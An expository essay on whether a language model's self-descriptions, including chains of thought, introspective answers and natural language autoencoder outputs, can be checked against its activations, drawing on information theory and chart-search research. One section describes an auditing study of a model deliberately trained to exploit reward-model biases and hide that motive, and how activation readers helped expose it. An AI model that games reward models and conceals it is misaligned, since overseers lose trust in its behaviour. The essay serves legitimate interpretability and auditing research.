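# Can a language model's descriptions of itself be compared with its internal representations?

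## Vectors, words and the argument that too much is lost between them

A large language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next piece, using arithmetic on long lists of numbers. People who want to know why a model gave a certain answer, or whether its internal representations included something missing from its output, usually want an explanation in words. Several kinds of text now offer such explanations, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used one kind in testing models before release. It is unsettled whether anyone can check these explanations against the numbers, partly because there is no obvious way to compare a sentence with a list of numbers.

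### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer adjusts the vector at every position using the previous layer's output at that position and earlier ones. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an *activation*. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

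In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", followed by a line break. The line break is a token, so the model holds a vector for it at every layer. The researchers took the vector from about two-thirds of the way up through the layers and generated a text from it. The text mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of its second line, which went on to end in "rabbit". Because a carrot would suggest a rabbit to anyone, the researchers also pushed the vector in a direction derived from the same text with "mouse" in place of "rabbit". This worked about half the time, and the line then tended to end in "mouse" or "house".

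An activation depends only on the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and the text up to that position. Later text has no influence because, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains, models of this design use only the current and earlier tokens at each position. Chance enters when the model picks the next token, which then becomes part of the text. The same weights and text therefore produce the same vector, apart from rounding differences.

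The reverse nearly holds as well. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position. The proof covers networks with smooth components, and its result can fail if the numbers are coarsely rounded, but billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same vector. They also recovered prompts exactly, using an algorithm that works from left to right. Given the text recovered so far, it tries tokens in the next position until one produces the observed vector. This requires the vectors from every position in a layer. A single last-position vector also determines the whole prompt in principle, but they left an efficient way of recovering the prompt from it to future work.

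### Three kinds of self-description

A *self-description* is a text offered as an account of a model's own computation. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) use the word in *Position* for what models write about their own behaviour and internal workings. A slightly wider use also includes text that a separate network generates from a model's activations. How each text is produced matters most for comparing it with internal states.

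A *chain of thought* is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Each token it writes becomes part of its input for later tokens. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare this to working memory. Information moves up through the layers and forward along the text, so a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it down. Reasoning with enough consecutive steps must therefore pass through the text at some point. This makes the chain of thought part of the computation as well as an account of it, though Korbak and colleagues call the account incomplete.

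A person can also ask the model about itself, such as which rule it followed or how sure it is. The model may answer by drawing on internal states that no outsider can see, which philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates this with hunger, which other people can only infer from outward signs such as your expression. The model may instead infer its answer from its own visible text, as any outsider could. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that such inference is the easier standard to meet, and is not what motivates claims that models have become aware of their own states. How far models have privileged access is contested enough that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, lists it among the field's core hypotheses.

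The remaining kind of text comes from an *activation reader*, a method that turns an activation into words. The simplest, the logit lens, needs no training. It applies the model's own final step to a vector from an intermediate layer and lists the most likely tokens (Denamganaï 2026, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*). LatentQA trains language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in words. A later paper, *Activation Oracles* (2025), tests models trained this way, which it calls activation oracles, in settings far from their training. In one demonstration, researchers trained a model to hint at the word "tree" without writing it. Given that model's activations, the oracle named both the word and the aim of the game. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) pairs a verbaliser, which describes an activation in English, with a reconstructor,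 which rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation close to the original.

An NLA's text differs from a chain of thought because, as Denamganaï notes, a separate model writes it after the fact, from one activation, and it never influences what the model under study does. Deleting a line from a chain of thought may change the answer, whereas an edit to an NLA's description has no effect on the model unless somebody deliberately feeds the edit back in, as the researchers did with the mouse.

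### Counting what a report keeps

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The *entropy* of a variable, written H, is the average number of bits of uncertainty about it before anyone looks:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of each outcome. When all outcomes are equally likely, this comes to the logarithm of their number. A fair eight-sided die has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of entropy, and three well-chosen yes-or-no questions will always find the number.

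Suppose someone rolls the die out of sight and reports only "high" (5 to 8) or "low" (1 to 4). Four numbers remain possible, so 2 bits of uncertainty remain. *Mutual information* is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes, on average, from the uncertainty about another:

I(roll; report) = H(roll) − H(roll | report) = 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

The report is *lossy*, which means that nobody can fully recover the roll from it. A report of "odd" or "even" would also keep 1 bit out of 3, but a different one. Mutual information measures how much information a report keeps but doesn't identify which facts it keeps.

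Now a listener hears the one-word report and guesses the roll from that alone. The roll, report and guess form a *Markov chain*, a sequence in which each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. A theorem called the data-processing inequality shows that the guess cannot carry more information about the roll than the report did, however shrewd the listener is. If the listener also glimpsed the die, the sequence would no longer be a Markov chain and the limit would no longer have to hold.

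Denamganaï models an NLA as such a chain, from a fact about what the model did, through the activation, to the explanation. This is because the verbaliser receives nothing from the model's run except the activation. A chain of thought has a more complicated diagram, since each token produced from one activation feeds into later ones.

### Informative, true, complete, similar

People praise a description as "accurate" or "faithful" when they may mean any of four things, and the die can pull them apart.

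If an eight-sided die lands on 7 and the reporter always swaps "high" and "low", the report will be "low". This is false, but it is as informative as the correct report to a listener who knows about the swap. "Between 1 and 8" is true of every roll, so it removes no uncertainty. Denamganaï's equivalent for language models is "the model is processing text", which is true of every activation. He scores an account c as −log μ(c), where μ(c) is the share of activations it is true of, so an account that always holds scores zero. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) describe the opposite case, arguing that a sentence can contain enough to identify the activation it came from and still be wrong about what that activation does.

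A *faithful* self-description is true of the computation it describes. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems or how well it matches human reasoning. A *confabulation*, a fluent claim that nothing in the model's input or state supports, can be highly plausible. Because a report can also be true by accident, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend causally on the internal property, so that changing the property would change the report.

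Describing a 7 as "high" is true but leaves out two of the three bits of information. Completeness therefore has to be assessed separately from truth, as it is in research on chains of thought. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its output, and distinguishes this from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the reasoning that took place.

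A report can be informative, true and complete without being similar to what it describes. The word "seven" reports the roll in full, but it looks nothing like a die. To call two things similar, we have to say in what respect they are similar and put both into a form that shows it. *Safire* (Nguyen and Gehlenborg, 2025) makes this point about software that searches collections of charts, where the form in which a system stores a chart determines which similarities it can test.

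### The argument from loss

These distinctions let us state a common suspicion about models' accounts of themselves as a precise argument. Its four premises come from separate literatures.

1. An activation carries more information than any practical text about it.
2. The text comes from the activation, so it cannot restore what it drops.
3. A faithful comparison of the two needs what the text dropped.
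4. No available check shows which parts survived.

Therefore nobody can faithfully compare a self-description with the internal state it describes.

The argument needs all four. The sections that follow test them premise by premise; what comes first is the case for believing each.

The usual evidence for premise 1 is a comparison of sizes. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, review methods that let models reason in vectors instead of words. They estimate that one token carries about 15 bits, enough to pick one item from a vocabulary of about 33,000, and that one internal vector carries about 40,960 bits, or 2,560 numbers of 16 bits each. At that rate, writing out a single vector would take about 2,700 tokens, or around four pages of English. An NLA uses hundreds of tokens to describe a vector, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's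 plain-language account of the method. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) makes the general point that putting reasoning into discrete symbols is lossy compression.

However, the larger figure is a storage size. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives a more careful version. A sequence of n tokens from a vocabulary of V items can encode at most Vⁿ different messages, or n log₂ V bits. A set of m vectors can hold m × d × log₂ B bits, where d is the number of coordinates that effectively carry information and B is the number of distinguishable values in each. This second formula assumes that every combination of values can occur. It gives the vectors' capacity, and how much of that capacity a trained model uses has to be measured.

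The die example illustrates premise 2, since nobody can recover the number rolled from the word "high". *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) makes the same argument in another field, where a data record is described in prose and a model produces an output from that prose. If the prose leaves a quantity uncertain, the output cannot settle it. The paper also concedes an obvious reply, which is to give the model the record itself. A similar reply applies to self-descriptions, since whoever reads an NLA's text often also has the *transcript*, meaning everything the model has read and written up to that point.

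Premise 3 is the step from saying that a description loses information to saying that it can't be compared with the vector. The argument needs this step because leaving things out does not by itself make a description impossible to check. The reasoning behind the premise is that comparing a sentence with a vector requires matching everything in both, and most of what is in the vector has no counterpart in the sentence. Research on chart search lends this some support. Nguyen and Gehlenborg found that systems can compare the data behind two charts, or the ways a user can interact with them, only when they have a formal specification of each chart.

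The argument needs premise 4 because, if a check could mark the parts of an activation that made it into the text, a careful reader could compare those parts and stay silent about the rest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that in general there is no ground truth for the information an activation encodes, and that nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly. Some errors are easy to catch by checking the prompt. In the rhyme experiment, for example, the NLA's text quoted a line about a white jacket that the prompt did not contain. Claims about the model's internal reasoning are harder to verify, as Anthropic concedes, because there is no text to check them against. Readers that answer questions have the same problem. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists hallucination, vagueness and a lack of verifiable faithfulness among their faults. It also describes how tests of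 these readers can mislead, because an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text alone. Its answers may then be correct without adding anything about the model's own processing to what the transcript already showed.

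## How chart search compares pictures, specifications and sentences

Some of the support for the third premise of the argument from loss comes from research on chart search. A chart-search system ranks the charts in a collection by their similarity to a query, such as an example chart or a sentence. Nguyen and Gehlenborg developed a conceptual framework, Safire, because designers of these systems had no systematic account of what makes two charts similar. They used it to analyse four existing systems but ran no experiments, and they left testing it with people who build such systems for future work.

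### What to compare, and in what form

Safire separates what a system compares from how it represents it. Five facets go into making a chart. *Data* covers the types of values and any processing, such as the choice of bin size. *Visual encoding* maps values to marks, such as the height of a bar. *Interaction* is what a reader can do with the chart, such as selecting part of it to see details. *Style* includes fonts, background colours and decoration, and *metadata* includes titles, legends and annotations. The facets overlap. Line thickness, for example, is encoding when it shows a quantity and style when it only makes the line easier to see. Safire also includes derived properties, which a person or program can find only once the chart exists. Some come from the data, such as clusters and outliers, and others from human perception, such as how alike two scatter plots seem to an observer.

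The attributes that matter depend on who is searching. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *WYTIWYR*, asked 40 people which attributes of various charts interested them, and they most often mentioned type, colour, trend and layout. Some evidence suggests that spelling out the attributes helps. *Show Me the Infographic I Imagine* (2026) describes a system that splits a request into several facets and weighs each one. Its 12 test users found the exact infographic they wanted in 22 of 24 tasks, compared with 11 of 24 using a system that rewrote the request as a single query.

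The other half of Safire concerns the *representation modality*, the form in which a system holds a chart for comparison. The four modalities are a raster image (a grid of coloured pixels), a vector image (a list of shapes and text), a specification (a structured file that defines the chart) and a description in natural language. Nguyen and Gehlenborg place them on two scales. *Information content* is how accurately somebody could recreate the chart from the representation, and how much meaningful information they could extract from it. *Visualisation determinism* is how far the representation guarantees one consistent picture without further interpretation.

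Specifications have the most information content, followed by vector images and then raster images. All three are deterministic, so a form can be deterministic and still rank low in information content, as raster images do. Language has low determinism, and its information content varies too much between descriptions to rank.

### One bar chart in four forms

For example, *Business Insider* published a bar chart of COVID-19 mortality by age, using figures from China's disease-control agency. It has eight bars, for age groups from 10–19 to 80 and over, and the tallest is at 14.8%.

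A raster image of the chart records only the colour at each position. A program can compare the image's overall look with that of other charts, but nothing in the file marks any pixel as part of a bar. In *Structure-aware Visualization Retrieval*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched with a chart that had two sets of bars. A network that compared only pixels returned a chart with one set, because the two charts seemed to show the same trend. A pixel search could make the same mistake if the mortality chart split each age group into men and women.

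A vector file lists eight rectangles with their positions and sizes, and often groups the ones that belong together. When Li and colleagues added this structure to the comparison, their system returned another chart with two sets of bars. The file still describes shapes, though, so a program has to use the axis to work out what a rectangle's height stands for.

The chart's specification, written in a language such as Vega-Lite, would explicitly assign age to the horizontal axis and mortality to the vertical one. It would also contain the eight rates and an instruction to draw bars. Software can compare the rates directly, or ignore them and look for any chart that plots a percentage against age.

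An English description might be "COVID-19 is far deadlier for the old than for the young". This description could match a line chart, a table or a newspaper paragraph with the same message, all of which would be hard to find by comparing rectangles, but it would be useless for finding charts with the same eight rates.

| Question about a second chart | Raster image | Vector image | Specification | English description |
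|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it look alike at a glance? | Yes | Yes | Yes, once drawn | Roughly, at best |
| Does it have one set of eight bars? | Only by interpreting the pixels | Yes | Yes | If the text mentions it |
| Does it plot the same rates? | By reading labels or measuring bars | From labels or bar heights | Yes | If the text lists them |
| Does it respond to the reader in the same way? | No | Sometimes | Yes, if the file defines it | If the text mentions it |
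| Does it make the same point about age and risk? | Only by interpreting the picture | Only by interpreting the shapes | Partly, by computing the trend | Yes, if the text makes the point |

Many entries in the last column are conditional because an English description can answer almost any of these questions, but only if its writer included the relevant information.

### Missing detail and multiple readings

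Nguyen and Gehlenborg call natural-language descriptions inherently ambiguous. Writers may describe the same chart differently for different readers, and two charts drawn from the same data can make much the same point. Nguyen and Gehlenborg conclude that this makes precise matching difficult, but that descriptions can also capture insights and context missing from the other forms. Calling descriptions lossy is an interpretation of their work, since they don't use the word and neither prove nor measure a loss. That interpretation also combines several ideas that are better kept separate.

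Having many descriptions for one chart isn't a problem in itself. "Seven", "7" and "one less than eight" all fully describe the same roll of an eight-sided die. It is a problem when one description fits many charts, which can happen for two reasons. One is loss, where the description leaves out detail. "Mortality is highest in the oldest group" has one clear meaning, but it fits any chart whose last bar is the tallest. The other is ambiguity, where the writer meant one thing but the reader cannot tell which. For example, "mortality rate" could mean deaths among people with a confirmed infection or deaths in the whole population.

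Only more detail can repair a loss, but an agreed definition can remove an ambiguity without adding any facts about the data. A picture can also be lossy without being ambiguous in Safire's sense. Suppose one specification contains individual case records and an instruction to calculate the rates, and another contains only the finished rates. Both can produce identical pixels, so nobody could tell from the picture which specification produced it.

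*nvBench 2.0* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of deliberately ambiguous chart requests. The researchers started from a clear chart, made some of its features uncertain, and had a language model write one request that covered all the resulting charts. In their example, the request is for the "gross trend" of comedy and action films by year. "Gross" could mean worldwide or local takings, and a trend could be shown as a line or bars, so four charts are correct. The full set has 7,878 requests and 24,076 charts, or about three valid charts per request. Because the requests were made ambiguous on purpose, these figures don't measure how ambiguous ordinary English is.

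Turning pictures into text before searching them seems to lose information. *Comparison of Text-Based and Image-Based Retrieval in Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) tested this on 40 questions about company earnings. Searching the images directly scored 32% higher, in relative terms, than searching text summaries of them on a standard measure of ranking. This is probably because whoever writes a summary has to guess which details later questions will need.

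Text does not always do worse, however. *ReGround* (2026) looked for the figure that a peer reviewer's comment referred to. Using captions alone, the right figure came in the top two 55.16% of the time, and adding the image raised this to 58.47%, a difference that chance could explain. But on 24.1% of figures, one method succeeded where the other failed. *ReGround* recommends combining the two scores.

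### The kind of description matters

Safire's most useful example for judging self-descriptions is the *chart construction*, a text that gives step-by-step instructions for building a chart. Nguyen and Gehlenborg point out that it functions as a specification written in ordinary language instead of a formal grammar. For the mortality chart, the steps would be to draw eight bars, label them with the age groups, and give each one a stated height. Anyone who followed them would get the data and layout right, and perhaps only the font and colours wrong. Nobody could redraw the chart from a one-line summary, even though that is also written in English. The loss therefore depends on the kind of text, and putting a chart into words does not by itself cause it.

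Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021), in *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*, offer a finer division. They collected 582 descriptions of 50 charts and sorted the 2,147 sentences into four levels, using the mortality chart as one of their examples:

1. Sentences about construction give the chart type, title, axes and scales. For the mortality chart, one of them lists the eight age groups.
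2. Statistical sentences report facts that a program could compute from the data, such as which group has the highest rate.
3. Sentences about patterns describe what a viewer perceives, for example that the rate climbs especially from the forties onwards.
4. Contextual sentences bring in outside knowledge. One participant linked the rise to weaker immunity and additional illnesses in older people.

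The first two levels need only the specification and its data. The third needs somebody or something to perceive the pattern, and the fourth needs knowledge from outside the chart. A sentence about immunity may well be true, but it can't be checked against the bars. So a description can leave out most of a chart and still include material that isn't in it.

Lim, Ahn and Kim (2025) point out in *ChartCap* that authors often write chart captions with the surrounding article in mind, so the captions mention things nobody could infer from the picture. A model trained on these charts and captions has to predict information that is absent from its input, and it learns to make things up.

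*Boosting Text-to-Chart Retrieval through Training with Synthesized Semantic Insights* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests chart search with two kinds of caption. Its system, ChartFinder, turns texts and chart images into vectors and ranks the images by how close their vectors are to the text's. The test used 882 charts, each with one English caption about its construction and another about its statistics and trends. ChartFinder ranked the right chart first for 96.15% of the construction captions and 67.80% of the others.

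Both captions are in words, so the medium cannot explain a gap of 28 percentage points. But the captions differ in more than genre. For *VisText*, Tang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2023) generated the construction captions by filling templates with information from each chart's specification, including its title. They then paid people to write the other captions and told them not to repeat what the first contained. The construction captions were also longer, averaging 255 characters against 177. A title can nearly identify a chart by itself, and it is usually printed on the image. Wu and colleagues have evidence that this printed text matters. On another set of charts, shrinking the whole image instead of cropping its edges, where titles and axis names sit, raised the scores of two similar models by 12 to 13 points.

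The 96.15% figure is also easy to overinterpret, because picking one chart out of 882 takes log₂ 882, or about 9.8 bits, far less than redrawing one takes. The construction captions in this test gave titles and axis ranges but no list of values, so a reader could use one to find the mortality chart and still be unable to draw its bars. Success in a small collection also doesn't carry over to a harder one. Wu and colleagues also built a test with 21,862 charts and much shorter queries, each for a chart with at least four close lookalikes. ChartFinder ranked the right chart first for 47.18% of the precise queries and 41.98% of the vaguer ones.

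Redrawing a chart from its caption is a stricter test of what the caption contains. Lim and colleagues had a language model write plotting code from each caption, ran the code, and measured how similar the new chart was to the original. This replaces a comparison between words and a picture with one between two pictures. People who checked captions by looking at the two charts side by side worked about 24 times faster than people who compared the caption with the original chart, and the two groups' judgements closely matched.

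### From charts to activations

As with charts, whether a text about an activation is lossy depends on the kind of text. A list of every number in the vector would be like a chart construction, exact but unreadable, while the paragraphs an NLA produces are closer to a summary. The NLA's reconstructor does the equivalent of redrawing a chart from its caption. It turns the text back into a vector, which software can compare with the original. An activation reader is itself a language model with a lot of outside knowledge, so it can add some of that knowledge to its description, like the sentence about immunity.

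The analogy is weaker for checking the result. Tang and colleagues could produce accurate construction captions automatically because every chart in their collection came with a specification, which recorded what each bar stood for. No such record exists for an activation vector. The model's weights and the transcript determine the vector, but neither records what it represents, which is what a reader of self-descriptions wants to know.

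Comparing a text with an activation also means comparing things in two different forms, whereas Safire mainly concerns comparing charts in the same form. ChartFinder does match text to images. It learned from 69,166 charts and 207,498 descriptions, which a language model wrote using information about each chart's data, axes and title. Researchers have no equivalent information about activations, so they cannot produce reliable descriptions this way to train a similar system.

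Finally, a person writes the caption for the mortality chart, and the wording doesn't affect the height of the bars. A chain of thought, by contrast, feeds into the computation it describes, and a model that is asked about itself has to write the description itself.

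## What a description cannot contain: the data-processing inequality

Premise 2 of the argument from loss is that a text made from an activation cannot restore what the activation drops. The data-processing inequality supports this premise only if the text depends on the fact in question through the activation alone. Some but not all kinds of self-description meet this condition.

### The theorem and its proof

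Write the Markov chain as Y → X → Z, where Y is a fact, X a signal that depends on it, and Z something made from the signal. Z then adds nothing about Y for someone who already has X, and the inequality states that

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X).

The proof uses the chain rule for mutual information, which lets us count what X and Z jointly carry about Y in either order:

I(Y; X, Z) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; Z | X)

I(Y; X, Z) = I(Y; Z) + I(Y; X | Z).

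In a Markov chain I(Y; Z | X) is zero, because Z adds nothing once X is known. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives

I(Y; X) = I(Y; Z) + I(Y; X | Z).

Mutual information is never negative, so I(Y; Z) cannot be larger than I(Y; X). The remaining term, I(Y; X | Z), is the loss, which measures how much more someone who had read only Z could learn about Y from X.

Suppose an eight-sided die is equally likely to land high or low, so the result carries 1 bit of information. A witness calls the result correctly 90% of the time, so the call carries 0.53 bits about it. Someone who cannot see the die repeats the call over a bad phone line, and the listener hears the word as spoken 80% of the time. The listener hears the true result if both steps go right or both go wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. What the listener hears carries only 0.17 bits about the result,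 0.36 fewer than the witness's call.

The theorem limits how much information a description can carry, not whether the description is true. A description can be true while carrying no information, so a true sentence in it does not prove that the activation contained the fact.

### Where the chain holds

For an activation reader such as an NLA, the chain is

fact → activation → description.

The inequality holds for facts about a particular run of the model, because the activation is all that the verbaliser gets from that run and, as Denamganaï adds, the randomness in its choice of words is independent of the rest. Reading more activations raises the limit on what the description can contain, but the description may not contain more. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built one NLA that reads 28 layers and another that also reads a weighted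 average of earlier positions. Adding the earlier positions helped the second NLA identify when a book was written, but made little difference on the other tests.

An activation oracle has a second input, the question:

fact → activation and question → answer.

A question written by someone who has read the transcript may reveal some of its contents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an oracle asked whether a model thought its user was Russian could guess a plausible answer from the question. They give more weight to unprompted descriptions.

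A chain of thought loops back on itself:

text so far → activations → next token → longer text → new activations → …

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applies the inequality to ordinary output, using the chain from input to internal representation to output. A model's output therefore cannot contain more information about the right answer than the prompt does, whatever the model's size. The argument holds only if the "internal representation" includes everything the output depends on. A single activation does not, because later layers also read from earlier positions.

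The text can also carry more information than an earlier activation about what the model did afterwards, because tokens are sampled at random. Suppose a model is equally likely to start a solution with algebra or with trial and error, and the choice is made only when it samples a token. No earlier activation could have contained more than the odds, but the text records the choice, and the rest of the computation follows from it.

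When someone asks a model about one of its earlier states, there are two routes to the answer:

transcript → earlier state → answer

transcript → answer.

The model computes its answer from the whole transcript, so the earlier activation does not limit what the answer can contain, and the answer can be correct without drawing on that activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this problem for asking a model afterwards whether it suspected a test, because the question lets the model combine clues that it had not combined at the time. They speculate that a verbaliser is less able to do this because it receives only one activation.

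### Facts that the transcript settles

Denamganaï uses the inequality to rank the kinds of evidence that someone monitoring a model might read. His Proposition 3.7 covers facts that the transcript alone settles, such as whether the user asked about trademark compliance. Let Y be such a fact, T the transcript, h an activation and Z its description, and suppose that the model's weights are independent of the conversation. Then

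I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T) = H(Y).

The transcript T leaves no uncertainty about Y, so it carries all H(Y) bits of information about it. The model computes h from the transcript and its weights, and the weights don't depend on this conversation, so Y → T → h is a Markov chain. By the data-processing inequality, h carries no more information about Y than the transcript does. The same inequality applied to Y → h → Z shows that the description Z carries no more information about Y than h does.

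The proposition also states that I(Y; Z | T) = 0. Someone who has read the transcript, and can work out everything that follows from it, learns nothing more about such facts from the description. This is why Denamganaï treats a transcript-reading judge as the upper limit in his experiments, rather than as a competitor to the NLA.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that some established tests of activation readers cover only facts that can be worked out from the input text. One set includes questions about, for example, the currency of a country named in the input. A reader trained on LatentQA, working from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, answered 64% correctly on average. Llama itself also scored 64% when given only the input text. With Ministral 8B, the reader scored 61% and the text alone 68%. Li and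 colleagues then trained a network to rebuild the input text from the activations, and had a model answer from the rebuilt text. On most tasks, this did about as well as the LatentQA reader. A reader could therefore score well on such tests by recovering the prompt and answering from it.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a last-position vector almost surely determines the whole prompt. For somebody who knows the weights and uses exact arithmetic, I(Y; h) therefore also equals H(Y), and all the information loss occurs between the vector and the words.

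The inequality sets a very high limit on what a description can contain, because an activation that determines the transcript also determines everything anyone could infer from it, including conclusions the model never reached. A verbaliser could draw such a conclusion itself and present it as part of the model's state without violating the inequality. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this the most worrying consequence of using a verbaliser whose workings are opaque.

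### Recomputing what the text leaves out

Premise 2 concerns what the text can restore, but the person reading the text may have other sources. Given the weights θ, the transcript determines every activation at every layer. The activations also determine the transcript, since the vectors that enter the network encode the tokens one by one. Writing H for all the activations up to some point, Denamganaï concludes that

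I(Y; H | θ) = I(Y; T | θ).

Anyone with the model's weights and the complete transcript, including any hidden instructions and reasoning, can rerun the model to recover every vector that a description left out. An NLA takes the activation as input, so whoever runs one has both the original and the lossy description at that moment.

A user who sees only the text of a conversation with a commercial model, however, could learn more from the activations than from the transcript, because the activations also carry information about the weights. One recipe with chocolate in it is very little evidence of why a model adds chocolate, but the activations behind it might contain traces of how the developer trained the model. Denamganaï identifies facts like this, about what a model computes, plans or intends, as those for which reading the activations can add to reading the transcript.

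### Knowledge stored in the verbaliser

Denamganaï treats fact → activation → description as a Markov chain whether or not the weights are known. For facts about the weights, this overlooks where the verbaliser comes from. It starts as a copy of the model it describes, so its own weights contain much of what that model learned:

model's training → activation → description

model's training → verbaliser's weights → description.

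Suppose half the models in a batch learned a secret from their training data, and a verbaliser is copied from each model. If each verbaliser ignored its input and recited the secret whenever it had one, its output would carry one full bit about whether its model had learned the secret, even if the activation carried none. Holding the weights fixed restores the Markov chain that the inequality requires, but it also fixes whether the model learned the secret, so the output can no longer carry any information about that.

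This gap complicates the most striking result in the NLA paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden motive to please reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly shared, from liking chocolate in recipes to disliking advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented faults in reward models.

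The NLA's training corpus contained nothing about the Oxford study, but the NLA started from the audited model's weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried it on nine prompts, including "What is your hidden goal?" and a request for a three-ingredient omelette recipe. For each prompt, they took the vector at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. The NLA's descriptions generally mentioned reward models more often as its training went on, apart from an unexplained spike around the midpoint. Some descriptions named the Oxford study even when the prompt was unrelated to it.

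Anthropic then had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 run whole audits with different sets of tools. It reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining the model's internals. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias.

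The NLA's advantage depended on what else an agent had access to. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the synthetic documents, often found the invented study almost immediately, and an NLA did not help them. NLAs also did not significantly increase how many individual quirks agents identified.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training drawing out knowledge that was latent in the audited model. Their interpretation could hold whether the study's name came through the activation or from the verbaliser's own weights, and the evidence fits both. One finding favours the activation. They trained this NLA on a layer just before the model's midpoint, while NLAs trained two-thirds of the way up often mentioned particular biases but did not mention reward models. If the verbaliser's weights were enough, the layer should not have mattered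 so much. But an activation can also act as a cue, and a vector that represented only a recipe and a wish to please might have been enough to make the verbaliser recall the study.

This hardly matters to the auditor, since the verbaliser got its knowledge from the audited model and the discovery is real either way. But it matters a lot for a claim about one moment, such as "the model was representing the Oxford study when it began its answer", because a model can have a fact stored in its weights without using it.

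Swapping the models can separate the two routes. Li and colleagues did this with invented people, each of whom had six attributes, such as a home country and a favourite food. They tested two kinds of reader on Llama 3.1 8B, one that needs no training and one trained on LatentQA. The models in this table had either learned the invented biographies or not:

| Model under study | Verbaliser | Correct answers, across attributes and readers |
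|---|---|---|
| Had learned them | Had not | 0% |
| Had learned them | Had learned them | 15% to 47% |
| Had not | Had learned them | 12% to 50% |

In the last row, a reader that faithfully reported the model's knowledge should have scored zero, because the model had none. Instead, the readers scored about as high as when the model had the knowledge. Some of the correct answers were probably luck, since each attribute in the last two rows had at most ten possible values. The experiment also used small models and readers that answer questions, so it does not show that NLAs fail in the same way.

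All of this is consistent with the data-processing inequality. The activation contained the person's name, and the verbaliser had memorised the biographies, so it could get the favourite food from the name alone. The model under study had not memorised them, so the answer was false as an account of what that model knew.

Other tests are designed to rule out the verbaliser's memory as a source of the information. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA from the ordinary version of Qwen3-8B, an open model, and used it to read 20 altered versions, each trained to keep a different word secret. The ordinary model contained no information about which word went with which version, so when a judge could guess the word from a description, the information must have come through the activation. For six of the words, the judge guessed more reliably from descriptions of vectors from an early layer than from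 descriptions of vectors from the layer used to train the NLA. *Activation Oracles* also includes tests on facts that researchers trained into a model and kept out of the input text. Activations can thus carry information that is absent from the transcript, and verbalisers can put some of it into words.

### Information that a reader can use

Mutual information measures how much a reader with unlimited computing power could learn. Such a reader can find the number's prime factors from either "391" or "17 × 23", but someone who cannot factorise can find them only from "17 × 23".

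Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that takes this difference into account. Let 𝒱 be the set of prediction rules that a particular reader is able to use. Each rule f turns an observation x into probabilities for Y. The uncertainty that remains after seeing X is the lowest average surprise that any available rule can achieve:

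H_𝒱(Y | X) = inf over f in 𝒱 of E[−log f[x](y)].

*Usable information* is the reduction in uncertainty compared with seeing nothing:

I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y | ∅) − H_𝒱(Y | X).

The definition requires that the reader can always ignore the observation, so usable information is never negative. If 𝒱 contains every possible rule, the measure becomes ordinary mutual information. If 𝒱 contains only linear predictions with normally distributed errors of fixed size, the measure becomes, apart from a scale factor, the fraction of variance explained (FVE), the usual score for NLAs. FVE can therefore be interpreted as a measure of what a limited predictor can extract.

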